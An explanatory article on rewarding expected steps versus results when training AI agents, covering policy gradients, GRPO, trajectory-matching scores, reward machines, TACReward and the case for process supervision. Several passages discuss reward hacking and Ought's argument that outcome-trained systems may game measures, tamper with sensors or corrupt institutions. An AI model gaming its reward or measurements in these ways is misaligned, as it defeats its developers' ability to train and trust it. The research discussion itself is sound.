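# Rewarding expected steps versus rewarding results in agent training

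## What an agent can be rewarded for

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to train AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools over many turns. The developer can choose to score the steps the agent took or only the result it reached. The choice matters because an agent can reach the right result through bad steps, or follow the approved steps and still get the wrong result.

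### How reward changes behaviour

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the standard vocabulary, in which an agent interacts with an environment. For a customer-service agent, the environment is the customer, the company's databases and the tools that read and change them. At each turn the agent takes an action, such as sending a message or calling a tool, and the environment returns a response. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A language model's policy assigns a probability to every possible next token (a fragment of text), given the conversation so far. The software draws each token from those probabilities, so two attempts at the same task often differ. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the agent's messages, its tool calls and the responses it got.

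A reward is a number that the scoring rule gives to a trajectory or to a step within it. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from the quantity that a large family of training methods tries to maximise, the expected reward:

J(θ) = E[R(τ)] = Σ p(τ) R(τ)

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable weights, τ for a trajectory, p(τ) for the probability that the current policy produces that trajectory, and R(τ) for its reward. The sum is over all possible trajectories. If a correctly handled request earns 1 and anything else earns 0, J is the proportion of attempts that succeed. The designers fix R, so training can raise J only by moving probability from low-reward trajectories to high-reward ones.

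Nobody can list every trajectory, so the trainer works from samples. The probability of a trajectory is a long product, with one factor for each action the policy chose and one for each response the environment gave. Only the policy's factors depend on θ, and the rest drop out when the trainer asks how J changes with the weights. What remains is

∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of action aₜ in situation sₜ, and ∇ marks the direction in which to adjust the weights. In words: run the agent, record what it did, and make every action in the record more likely, in proportion to the reward for the whole. The trainer needs no theory of how customers or databases behave.

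Most methods also subtract a baseline from the reward, so that training makes the actions in a poor attempt less likely. The widely used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several attempts at the same task and uses their average reward as the baseline. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average reward is 0.25, so the success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, before a rescaling step.

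In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects demonstrations, often from human experts or a stronger model, and trains the model to reproduce them token by token. The model makes no attempts of its own and receives no score. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless rewrites the fine-tuning update as a reinforcement-learning update, with a reward of 1 if the model's response matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. *GFT* (2026) derives the same equivalence. The rewritten update is also weighted by one divided by the probability of the response. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the expert's response, ordinary reinforcement learning would sample it about once in a million attempts. The weight multiplies that one success by a million, which cancels the rarity. This is why fine-tuning can teach behaviour that a model would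 almost never find by itself. Wu and colleagues also blame the weight for unstable training, since it makes the update very large when the model gives the expert's response a low probability.

### A refund, scored by result and by steps

Suppose a customer asks an online shop for a refund. The shop expects its agent to (A) verify the customer's identity, (B) look up the order, (C) check the refund policy, (D) issue the refund and (E) confirm it to the customer.

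An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or the final state. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated retail and airline service tasks, scores agents this way, using the database at the end of the conversation as the final state. Each task is designed to have only one correct final database. An attempt earns 1 if the database matches and the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. The order of the look-ups and the wording of the conversation don't affect the score. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can therefore issue a return without the explicit confirmation that store policy requires and still earn full reward.

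An adherence reward measures how closely the list of events matches an expected list, called the template. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, includes a sample refund task that checks both the result and the steps. The final state must show a resolved ticket and a processed refund, and the record must contain three tool calls, which verify identity, process a refund of at most 100 and send a confirmation. The guide uses these checks to test finished agents, but a developer can also use them as rewards.

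A few variants of the refund show where the scores differ. The last column gives the verdict of a competent step judge, a person or model that rates each step on its merits rather than against a fixed sequence.

| What the agent did | Final database | Outcome reward | Match with template A–B–C–D–E | Step judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | Correct refund | Full | Full | Approves every step |
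| A, C, B, D, E | Correct refund | Full | Full only if the template ignores order | Approves every step |
| B, C, D, E | Correct refund | Full | A is missing | Rejects D, since nobody checked who was asking |
| A, B, C, D, E, with the wrong amount at D | Wrong refund | None | Full if the template lists only event names | Rejects D |
| A, B, C, then a refusal because the refund period is over | Correctly unchanged | Full | D and E are missing | Approves every step |

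The standard complaint against outcome rewards is that an agent can skip a required step, such as an identity check, and still be rewarded. Regulated industries have real examples of such steps. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that file the same dispute over a bank transaction. Under a US rule called Regulation E, a bank that wants written confirmation of a complaint made by phone must tell the customer so and give the address. Only one of the agents does this, but the dispute records are identical, so a check of the final state accepts both. The paper calls the non-compliant run a "false-pass" and gives each run separate verdicts on outcome and process. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, also has separate measures for the final database and the procedural quality of the dialogue.

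The refusal in the last row shows the corresponding problem with templates. The agent did what a good employee would do, but lost marks because the designer wrote the template for a customer who was owed a refund. Such cases are common in service work. In one τ-bench airline task, a customer wants to change a basic economy ticket. The rules forbid it, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook.

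What a reward depends on is separate from when the agent receives it. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training set-up in which all reward arrives at the end of the run. Most of it is for completing the task, but some is for following style guides or using specific tools. This reward is partly a process reward, meaning one that depends on the steps taken, even though it arrives only once. The learner may also see every step when the reward is based only on the outcome. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines outcome supervision as giving the learner the whole trajectory but no labels for which steps were correct. Process supervision adds a valid-or-invalid label for every step, and intermediate schemes label one step in every few. These labels cost money because an expert or a formal checker has to produce each one.

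### Four different things called "process"

Writers on AI use "process" loosely. In 2022 Ought, the research organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, published an influential argument for supervising process. It defined process-based systems as ones that break a task into parts a human can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning steps. The definition covered human demonstrations, feedback on sub-tasks and imitation of actions that look sensible in advance. That is too broad for a debate about rewards, where at least four signals need to be separated.

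Matching a fixed template is the simplest thing to reward. A program compares the logged events with a prewritten list, which can specify every step in order or just a single condition such as "A before D". The check takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but it cannot distinguish a sensible departure from a careless one. Anthropic's guide describes checking for tool calls in a set order as "too rigid", because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers had not thought of.

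A reward can instead measure resemblance to an expert's trajectory. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) split an expert's solution into steps. They give the model the problem and the expert's steps up to some point, let it reason privately, and reward it according to how similar its next action is to the expert's. The reasoning isn't scored, so the model has more freedom than under supervised fine-tuning. This is still an adherence reward, but whereas a template lists what a designer thought necessary, an expert's trajectory can also include incidental choices, such as finding the order by email address when the order number would have worked as well. A demonstration also covers only one case, while a template can cover thousands of refunds.

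A step judge scores steps without matching them to a sequence. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trained version, the process reward model, which takes the problem, the steps so far and the current step, and returns a score for that step. The paper notes that the score can express either whether the step is correct in itself or how much it is expected to contribute to a right final answer. In the refund case these can conflict. Paying out without an identity check brings the agent closer to the correct final database, so a judge trained to predict that outcome could rate the step highly, while a judge of correctness should reject it.

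*TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes matching a reference trajectory from judging steps on their merits. It calls a reward "trajectory-invariant" if it depends only on properties that can be verified from the agent's tool calls and the tools themselves (whether the calls are well formed, whether they run, whether the answer is right) and never on similarity to a reference trajectory. All valid solutions then earn the same maximum reward, regardless of the order of independent steps, whereas a reward tied to a reference trajectory arbitrarily favours one valid path. The checks in *TIER* are automatic, so judging steps on their merits doesn't always require a model or a person.

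An agent can also be rewarded for staying close to a reference policy, which is measured by comparing probabilities rather than events. The developer keeps a trusted earlier policy, often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and subtracts a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the trained policy's probabilities move away from those of the reference. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the standard form of training on human preferences. The penalty does not depend on whether a step is correct. If the reference policy usually skips identity verification, an agent that learns to verify identity every time is penalized for the change.

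A result about one of these signals may therefore not hold for another. If a step judge helps an agent learn from fewer attempts, the benefit might come from having feedback at every step, which a template can also provide. It might instead come from the judge's ability to approve a route that nobody wrote down, in which case the result doesn't support using templates. Failures don't necessarily carry over either. A smooth explanation may sway a model that judges steps, but not a program that counts entries in a tool log. CXBench separates the two kinds of check. Fixed rules check order and permissions, a language model judges matters of meaning such as misleading promises, and a run passes on process only if it passes both.

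### Where the sides part

One problem throughout the dispute is credit assignment, which means working out which steps of a trajectory deserve credit or blame for its result. A single score for the whole trajectory can't do this, because the basic update treats every action alike. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts the typical length of an agent's trajectory at 10 to more than 100 turns, and notes that with a single score, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. In the refund with the wrong amount, an outcome reward discourages the identity check as much as the mistake.

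Reward hacking means getting a high reward by behaviour the designers did not want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true goal leads to poor performance on that goal. Outcome checks and templates are both such stand-ins. Wang and colleagues tie reward hacking to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Skalse and colleagues also proved that, if the agent may adopt any policy, including random ones, a stand-in is completely safe from hacking only if it or the true reward is constant.

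Developers and researchers have settled on three positions. Some would reward the expected steps, because steps give the agent more feedback to learn from and because some of them, like the identity check, matter in their own right. Others would reward only the result, because designers cannot foresee every good way to reach it. Others would reward the result but penalize the agent for straying from a trusted policy. They disagree over which reward teaches an agent the most from limited data, which works best on unfamiliar tasks, how much each allows for unplanned solutions, and how easily an agent can exploit each one.

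## How a match with expected steps is scored

Many different rules can score how closely an agent's log matches a template or an expert's trajectory. Some give credit only for an exact match, while others give partial credit or check just a few conditions. An agent learns to handle refunds carelessly if the rule scores a careless refund higher than a careful one.

The refund template was ABCDE (verify identity, look up the order, check the policy, refund, confirm). Four departures from it bring out the differences between the rules:

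- BACDE looks up the order before verifying the customer. This is harmless as long as the agent discloses nothing in between.
- ABDE skips the policy check.
- DABCE pays first and makes its checks afterwards.
- A padded run performs all five steps in order but mixes in five pointless searches of the help pages.

If the customer was entitled to the money, all four runs leave the database correct, so an outcome reward would give them all full scores.

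### All-or-nothing rules

The strictest rule is exact match, which gives a reward of 1 if the two lists are identical and 0 otherwise. All four departures score 0, including the harmless one.

Developers often apply exact match to one tool call at a time. *SpaceTools* (2025), a study of models that use tools for spatial reasoning, includes a comparison method of this kind. The researchers collected traces from Anthropic's model Claude and cut each trace of T turns into T exercises. In each exercise, the model being trained receives the conversation so far and produces the next turn. On a tool-call turn, it earns 1 only if it uses the required tags and its tool name and arguments exactly match Claude's. A mismatch doesn't affect later exercises, because each one starts from Claude's history. The tools also don't have to run during training, which saves money, but the model never has to deal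 with the consequences of its own earlier choices.

A looser rule requires only that all the expected steps are present, in any order. This is often reasonable. *EnvFactory* (2026) notes that an agent can make independent read-only calls in different orders, so it combines a trajectory match with a check of the final state. In the refund task, the any-order rule correctly accepts BACDE and rejects ABDE. But it also accepts DABCE, in which the agent paid the refund before identifying the customer.

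Both rules provide very little training signal. If every attempt in a GRPO group scores 0, each score equals the group average and the update has nothing to reinforce. Most recent work therefore gives partial credit for partial matches.

### Partial credit within a tool call

A tool call has a name, a set of argument names and a value for each argument. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, score each part separately. For the tool names they use the overlap between two sets:

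r_name = |N_G ∩ N_P| / |N_G ∪ N_P|

Here N_G is the set of tool names in the reference calls and N_P the set in the agent's calls. The ratio is the number of names in both sets divided by the number in either. Each reference call then earns up to one point for the overlap between argument names, calculated in the same way, and one point for every argument value that is identical. A program pairs the agent's calls with the reference calls in whatever way gives the highest total, R_max. If S_max is the highest total possible, the reward is

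R_correct = 6 · R_max / S_max − 3

which runs from −3 to 3. The agent can earn one more point for putting its output in the required format.

Suppose the reference call is a refund with two arguments, order 1001 and an amount of 40. The maximum is 4 points: one for the tool name, one for the argument names and two for the values. An agent that refunds 400 instead of 40 gets 3 points, which gives a reward of 1.5. An agent that calls the wrong tool, one that issues store credit, with the right order number and amount loses only the point for the tool name, so it also gets a reward of 1.5.

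Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MATCH*, object to this because correct arguments have no value if they go to the wrong tool. Their rule gives 0.4 for the correct tool name, another 0.3 if the argument names are also all correct, and a final 0.3 if the values are all correct too. The refund of 400 earns 0.7 and the store credit earns 0.

Both papers tested their rules against stricter ones. Qian and colleagues trained small models on 4,000 examples and tested them on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. They compared their original reward with three coarser versions. The coarsest was exact match on the whole set of calls. Replacing the original reward with exact match lowered overall accuracy from 46.2% to 36.7% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 44.1% to 36.0% for a Llama model with 3 billion. For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters,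 accuracy fell only from 53.0% to 51.4%.

The totals hide an odd difference between models. In the smallest model, accuracy on one large category of function calls fell only from 78.0% to 76.4%, but accuracy at recognising that none of the available tools was suitable fell from 56.4% to 12.2%. The Llama model showed the reverse, with much worse calls and almost no change in recognising unsuitable tools. So partial credit helped, but it is hard to say what the models learned from it. Accuracy on multi-turn tasks stayed below 6% for every model and every version of the reward, so this comparison is weak evidence about long agent trajectories.

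Liu and colleagues used the same 4,000 examples with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On API-Bank, a test of tool use in dialogue, their gated reward reached 72.2% accuracy. Accuracy was 65.3% when they substituted ToolRL's reward but kept their method of choosing training examples, and 64.8% with a binary reward. They also tried seven ways of dividing the weight among the three levels, and all scored between 69.3% and 72.5%, so the result doesn't depend on the particular weights.

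The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate, because the two rewards also differ in other ways. ToolRL gives some credit for argument names that are only partly right, while MATCH gives none. MATCH did better despite being stricter here, so finer grading isn't always an improvement. Giving partial credit to calls that are partly useful seems to matter more.

Methods also differ in how they treat extra calls. Liu and colleagues divide the total by the number of reference calls and ignore any call left over, so omitting a call lowers the score but adding one does not. *PACT* (2026), which trains agents on multi-turn tool use, pairs calls by similarity in much the same way but divides by the number of calls the agent made, so extra calls lower the score.

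All these rules need reference calls, which go out of date. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that a developer who adds, changes or retires a tool has to regenerate the reference data, whereas checks that run against the tools adjust automatically.

### The similarity ratio

One common formula penalises omissions and extras together:

similarity = 2M / T

The score is 2M/T, where M is the number of matched elements and T is the combined length of the two lists. Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. Deng and colleagues use this ratio to compare the text of a model's next step with the expert's. Their program finds the longest unbroken stretch the two texts share, then looks for further matches to the left and right of it. Output in the wrong format scores −1.

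Text similarity is a crude measure of how similar two actions are. If the text is compared character by character, "issue refund of 45" and "issue refund of 95" share 17 of their 18 characters and score 0.94.

*SPEAR* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies the ratio to whole traces. It sets M to the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of steps that appears in both traces in the same order, with gaps allowed. It also derives the formula, 2M/T, from the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the agent's steps that match, and recall is the share of the template's steps that the agent covered.

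In the refund task, BACDE shares four steps in order with the template (ACDE, for example), so it scores 2 × 4 / 10 = 0.80. ABDE shares four steps too but is one step shorter, so it scores 2 × 4 / 9 = 0.89. The padded run has full recall, but half its steps are useless, so it scores 2 × 5 / 15 = 0.67. The table compares these scores with those from the all-or-nothing rules and from a rule that requires A and C to come before D.

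| Run | Exact match | All five steps, any order | Similarity ratio | A and C before D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCDE | Accepts | Accepts | 1.00 | Accepts |
| BACDE (harmless swap) | Rejects | Accepts | 0.80 | Accepts |
| ABDE (no policy check) | Rejects | Rejects | 0.89 | Rejects |
| DABCE (pays before checking) | Rejects | Accepts | 0.80 | Rejects |
| ABCDE with five useless steps | Rejects | Accepts | 0.67 | Accepts |

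The ratio is higher for the run without a policy check than for the harmless swap, and it is the same for the harmless swap as for paying first and checking later. Omitting a step scores higher than moving one in any template with more than one step, because a moved step leaves one unmatched element in each list, while a missing step leaves only one in total. For a template of n steps, moving one step gives 1 − 1/n and omitting one gives 1 − 1/(2n − 1).

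If a GRPO group contained only BACDE and ABDE, their average score would be about 0.84, and the update would make ABDE, which skips the policy check, more likely and BACDE, the safe run, less likely. Adding an outcome reward wouldn't change this, because both runs leave the database in the correct state and would receive the same bonus.

The precedence rule scores all five cases correctly because the designer has specified which orderings matter. However, it gives no partial credit, ignores padding, and places no constraints on steps B and E.

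Some evidence suggests that scoring order helps. Li and colleagues trained a small model to follow the reasoning of a stronger one. The reward was one point for a correct answer plus half the similarity ratio. Replacing the ratio with an overlap measure that ignores order lowered accuracy from 30.6% to 28.2% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and from 31.8% to 29.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. That was no better than using no step reward, which gave 28.4% and 29.8%. However, the differences between the ordered and unordered rewards are small, about 12 of 500 questions on MATH and 4 of 198 on GPQA, averaged over three runs.

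The result also depends on what counts as a step. SPEAR's program extracts formulas and assignments from mathematical reasoning, and verb-object pairs from scientific reasoning. When Li and colleagues matched the raw text instead, accuracy fell about as much as when they ignored order.

The extraction can be brittle, as one of Li and colleagues' chemistry examples shows. The teacher's last step "adds" a "carbon unit", while the student's "removes" a "methylene unit". The first two steps match and the third does not, so the score is 4/6, or 0.67. The student described the reaction backwards, but it would have received the same score for correctly writing that the reagent adds a methylene unit, because "methylene unit" still differs from the teacher's "carbon unit". Li and colleagues acknowledge that valid reasoning can also score lower when it departs from the teacher's ordering.

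### Alignment cost

Process mining, a field that studies business processes through their event logs, has a more flexible way to compare a record with an expected procedure. An alignment places the two sequences side by side and leaves a gap wherever one has a step that the other lacks. Each gap adds a penalty, and the program looks for the arrangement with the lowest total. If the expected procedure is ABCDE, the run ABDE has one gap, at C. The run BACDE has two, because either A or B must be left unmatched once in each sequence.

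Fitness converts the cost into a score:

fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment) / (cost if nothing matched)

If every gap has a penalty of 1 and each side is a single fixed sequence, fitness equals the similarity ratio. There are T − 2M unmatched elements and the worst-case penalty is T, so the formula reduces to 2M/T. The scores for BACDE and ABDE are again 0.80 and 0.89.

Alignment becomes more useful when the designer gives steps different weights. Suppose the penalty is 5 for leaving out the policy check (C) and 1 for every other gap. ABDE then has a penalty of 5 out of a worst case of 13, for a fitness of 0.62. BACDE has a penalty of 2 out of a worst case of 14, for a fitness of 0.86. The careful run, BACDE, now ranks higher, but only because the designer decided in advance that C was important.

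The other advantage is that one side of the alignment can be a process model instead of a fixed list. A process model is a diagram of permitted behaviour, and it can contain choices and loops. A model that permits any step at any time would fit every record perfectly, so process mining also measures precision, with a somewhat different meaning from the one above. At each point in the record, precision is the number of next steps the record shows divided by the number the model allows. If the record shows one next step and the model allows four, precision at that point is 0.25.

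### Reward machines

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a general form of the precedence rule. The reward is a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of internal states that moves between them when certain events occur. The designer specifies the states, the events that cause each move and the reward for each move. A separate labelling function detects which events have happened in the environment.

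The main example is a robot in an office. The machine starts in one state and moves to another when the robot picks up coffee. If the robot then reaches the office, the machine gives a reward of 1 and stops. If the robot steps on a decoration at any point, the machine stops and gives no reward. Another machine requires both coffee and mail. It has separate states for having only the coffee, only the mail, or both, so the robot can collect them in either order.

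A machine for refunds can have the same shape. It needs four states: no checks done, identity verified, policy checked, and both done. A refund earns a reward of 1 if both checks are done, and otherwise ends the task with no reward. On BACDE, the look-up leaves the state unchanged, the identity and policy checks move the machine to the "both done" state, and the refund earns the reward. On ABDE, the agent earns nothing because only the identity check is done before the refund.

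Machines can also branch. If the policy check shows that the refund period is over, the machine can move to a state in which refusing earns a reward of 1 and refunding earns 0, so a correct refusal is no longer penalized. The designer still has to foresee the branch, but doesn't have to list every sequence of events that might lead to it.

According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, these machines can distinguish between histories if a finite set of regular expressions, the patterns used in text search, can tell them apart. This covers sequences, loops, conditions and safety constraints. A machine cannot count without limit, because it has only finitely many states. It can express "no more than three refunds", for example, but not "as many confirmations as refunds, in any order and however many there are". For a finite template, a machine can express exact match, the any-order rule and the precedence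 rule.

Toro Icarte and colleagues note that programs can translate other specification languages into reward machines, so designers don't need to draw the diagram by hand. One such language is linear temporal logic, which can formally express statements such as the precedence rule "A happens before D". *AgentLTL* (2026) uses temporal-logic rules like this one to train agents that call tools. Its reward is a weighted sum of compliance with the rules, correctness of the answer (an outcome reward) and closeness to a reference list of tool calls (a trajectory match).

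A machine's structure can also speed up learning. Suppose the robot reaches the office without coffee. An ordinary learner learns only that this brought no reward. A learner that can see the machine's rules can also work out what reward the same move would have brought in every other state of the machine, including the one where the robot has coffee, so it learns the way to the office before it has made a delivery. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that, with a standard learning algorithm on small problems, reusing experience this way still leads to the best policy.

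Another of the paper's methods gives no such guarantee. It trains a separate skill for each move of the machine and rewards each skill for finishing as soon as possible, which can produce a worse result overall. For example, the coffee-fetching skill goes to the nearest coffee station even when a different station would make the whole trip shorter. The paper also describes reward shaping, which rewards intermediate progress without changing which policies are best.

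The weak point of a reward machine is the labelling function. A program can easily recognise a tool call in a log, but deciding whether a message confirms a refund requires some understanding of language. Ordinary reward machines also give fixed rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) shows that they can't represent noisy rewards and extends them to handle noise.

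### TACReward

*Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports the most complete experiment with alignment scoring. Its method, TACReward (short for Trace, Alignment and Check), rewards a model for organising its mathematical reasoning the way a stronger model does. The experiment uses written solutions to problems, with no tools or customers, but the same scoring would work on an agent's log.

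The model being trained writes several solutions to a problem, and the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, writes one. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then converts each solution into a list of activities. It must choose the label for every line from a fixed set of 20, such as "Formulate Strategy", "Apply Known Formula", "Simplify Expression" or "Check Validity". The labels describe the kind of step and leave out its content.

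Next, an algorithm called the Inductive Miner turns each of the trained model's lists into a process model. If a list has no repeated activities, the process model is that sequence. If activities repeat, the process model allows other sequences too. For example, if B is followed by C and then by B again, the miner infers a loop that could run any number of times. A program then aligns the teacher's list with the process model and calculates fitness and precision. The reward is the F1 score of the two, between 0 and 1, and Lee and colleagues add it to the rewards for a correct answer and for the required format.

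TACReward was tested with GRPO and three other training algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) scores one response at a time against a baseline, often a learned prediction of the reward. Like GRPO, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples a group of responses, but it compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) is a variant of GRPO that limits the size of updates for whole responses instead of single tokens. All runs started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and lasted 240 training steps.

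The paper reports results on seven benchmarks but leaves two, MATH-500 and AIME 2024, out of its averages because the questions may have been in the model's training data. The average scores below cover the other five.

| Training algorithm | Without TACReward | With TACReward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 22.3 | 20.8 |
| RLOO | 20.4 | 21.6 |
| GRPO | 19.9 | 22.5 |
| GSPO | 17.2 | 30.7 |

The last figure differs from the paper's. Lee and colleagues report that TACReward raises GSPO's score by 89%, from 17.2 to 32.5, but the first number is an average over five benchmarks and the second over all seven. On the same five benchmarks, the score rises from 17.2 to 30.7, a gain of 79%. The paper's average for its supervised baseline, 24.3, also covers seven benchmarks, and on those five it is 19.4. GSPO without TACReward therefore did worse than the baseline, so it was an easy method to improve on.

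More than half of the corrected gain comes from one test, the mathematics section of South Korea's college entrance exam, where the number of correct answers rose from 5 to 16 out of 30. The average over the other four benchmarks still shows a large improvement, from 17.3 to 25.1.

The one negative result also comes from this exam. PPO with TACReward answered four fewer questions correctly than PPO alone, but did slightly better on the other four benchmarks combined. A difference of four questions is little basis for Lee and colleagues' suggestion that PPO suffers because it depends on more frequent rewards. RLOO's gain is just as uncertain, since it comes from three extra correct answers on the 2025 AIME, another 30-question exam. GRPO's improvement is modest but more convincing, because it appears on four of the five benchmarks and the fifth is unchanged.

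In longer training runs of 3,000 steps, GSPO with TACReward also raised a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on the five benchmarks from 40.8 to 52.2, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model's from 32.2 to 33.7. The paper compares these models with ones that other teams trained by different methods. Its table includes no model trained for 3,000 steps with GSPO alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from TACReward.

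Lee and colleagues also ran ablations, removing one part of the method at a time. Training on fitness alone made the model's reasoning longer, and training on precision alone made it shorter. A plausible reason is that the Inductive Miner turns reasoning that repeats many activities in many orders into a permissive process model, which can reproduce almost any teacher's list. Precision penalises this permissiveness, and the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to write less.

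On a problem about a number game, the fitness of the model's reasoning fell from 0.78 to 0.54 with TACReward, but precision rose from 0.20 to 0.67 and the F1 score from 0.32 to 0.60. The average across the five benchmarks was 24.3 with fitness alone, 26.7 with precision alone and 30.7 with both. Removing the fixed list of 20 activities reduced the 30.7 average to 25.7.

Lee and colleagues also tried weaker teachers. DeepSeek-R1 solved 94% of the training problems and the weakest teacher solved 68%, yet the students' average on the five benchmarks fell only from 16.5 to 13.6. They conclude that the teacher's reasoning needs the right structure but doesn't have to be correct.

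Each label records the type of step, so a wrong simplification gets the same label as a right one. A teacher that makes frequent errors can therefore still serve as a reference if it plans, calculates and checks in a sensible order. But the matching score doesn't measure whether the student's steps are correct, so only the reward for the final answer can train the student to be correct.

However, the experiment did not include a student trained without a teacher, so the similar scores could also mean that the matching reward made little difference with any teacher. The students also scored far below the 32.2 that the paper reports elsewhere for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model before training, which suggests that the conditions differed.

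Lee and colleagues propose extending TACReward to tasks with an established procedure, where a designer can write the reference sequence, so no teacher is needed. Their example is loan assessment, with the steps that a credit analyst should follow. The reward would then be a template match like the one in the refund task, and it would miss the same kind of error. An agent that performed every step in order but misread the applicant's income would still receive full marks for procedure.

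## The case for rewarding the steps

Supporters of step rewards accept that scoring the procedure can miss errors. But they argue that some tasks have no result to score, that a measured result can be misleading, and that in some jobs the procedure is part of what the customer is owed.

### Tasks with no result to measure

In Ought's 2022 essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun begin their argument with tasks whose results arrive too late to learn from. Nobody can score a forecast of a vaccine's effects over several decades in time to train the forecaster. Policy decisions and theoretical research have the same problem. Results come quickly and easily for other tasks, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in a short conversation. They argue that if developers train only on results, AI will get good at persuasion long before it gets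 good at planning.

Their alternative is to break a long task into short ones that make sense by themselves. For example, to decide whether iron supplements would help a particular person, a system could define the question, search for papers, see whether each one reports a randomised trial on similar people, and combine the studies that do. A person can check each step without waiting to find out whether the iron helped. The system can even do the splitting, because that is also a short task that people can demonstrate and rate.

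Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that people often trust work because of its structure. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its deployment plan and its modules were familiar. Archaeologists date the first stone tools by reasoning about the layer of sediment around them, and no one can check the date directly.

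The essay also argues that systems can game outcome measures. These measures can only capture whether things seem good, and a capable enough system will find the cases where seeming good is easier than being good. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect such systems to eventually tamper with sensors or corrupt institutions if that raises the score. If people instead understand each part of the system and why it is there, training doesn't need a final measure that the system could game. But step ratings are also measures, so the argument depends on people rating steps well. *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* traces the idea to Ought and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and notes that a version of it is now called MONA.

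This reasoning supports step judges better than it supports templates. A programmer trusts a program after working out what each line does. A template match shows only that an event of the right type took place, which is much weaker grounds for trust.

### The pull of the final score

Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that a developer can almost always improve a system on any single metric by training it end to end, which means adjusting all its parts together to raise the final score. The parts then lose their separate meanings, and nobody can inspect them one at a time. This happened in computer vision and language processing, where end-to-end systems replaced structured ones and did much better on standard tests.

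They hoped that a system built from understood parts could resist this. One part would review every proposed change and reject any that raised the final score by making the parts' roles less clear. They admit that this protects only individual systems, and only if parts with a definite role can be distinguished fairly clearly from parts without one.

A reader objected in the comments that developers would have no reason to build in such a rule, since they would face strong pressure to optimise for the outcome. The reader thought cost was a more likely reason for modular systems to survive. A company making a robot arm could buy a general-purpose vision network, with the cost of training shared among many customers, instead of training one large network from scratch. Developers might also worry that a system trained only on outcomes would misbehave in unfamiliar conditions.

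Another commenter questions whether structured systems are easier to understand. If an engineer knows what outcome a system was optimised for, and in what environment, its failures may be easier to predict than those of a hand-written program with thousands of lines. People's limited time would then be better spent on specifying the outcome. This objection is stronger for larger procedures. A manager can inspect a five-step refund in a minute, but few people could inspect a process with a thousand parts that quickly.

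### Reasoning that people endorse

A language model usually writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI argued for rewarding each correct step in that chain. Rewarding only the final answer can reinforce reasoning that no one would approve of, as long as the answer is right. Rewarding the steps trains the model to produce reasoning "endorsed by humans", which should also be easier to read.

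Safety measures often make a model less capable, an effect researchers call an alignment tax. OpenAI reported a negative alignment tax in mathematics, because a reward model trained on steps picked out correct solutions more reliably than one trained on final answers. The reward models in that test chose among finished solutions, so it didn't show how step rewards affect a model's own reasoning. OpenAI also said it did not know whether the result would extend beyond mathematics.

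The argument also assumes that the steps a model writes are the ones that produce its answer, but work from 2025 and 2026 suggests this is true only some of the time.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's answer depends on the steps it writes. They took a correct solution, put an error in one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. If the answer depends on the written steps, the error should carry through. For a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the steps shaped the answer on difficult problems but made little difference on easy ones. Altered numbers and operations led to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, while numerical errors did so in 64.5% of cases on harder multi-step arithmetic.

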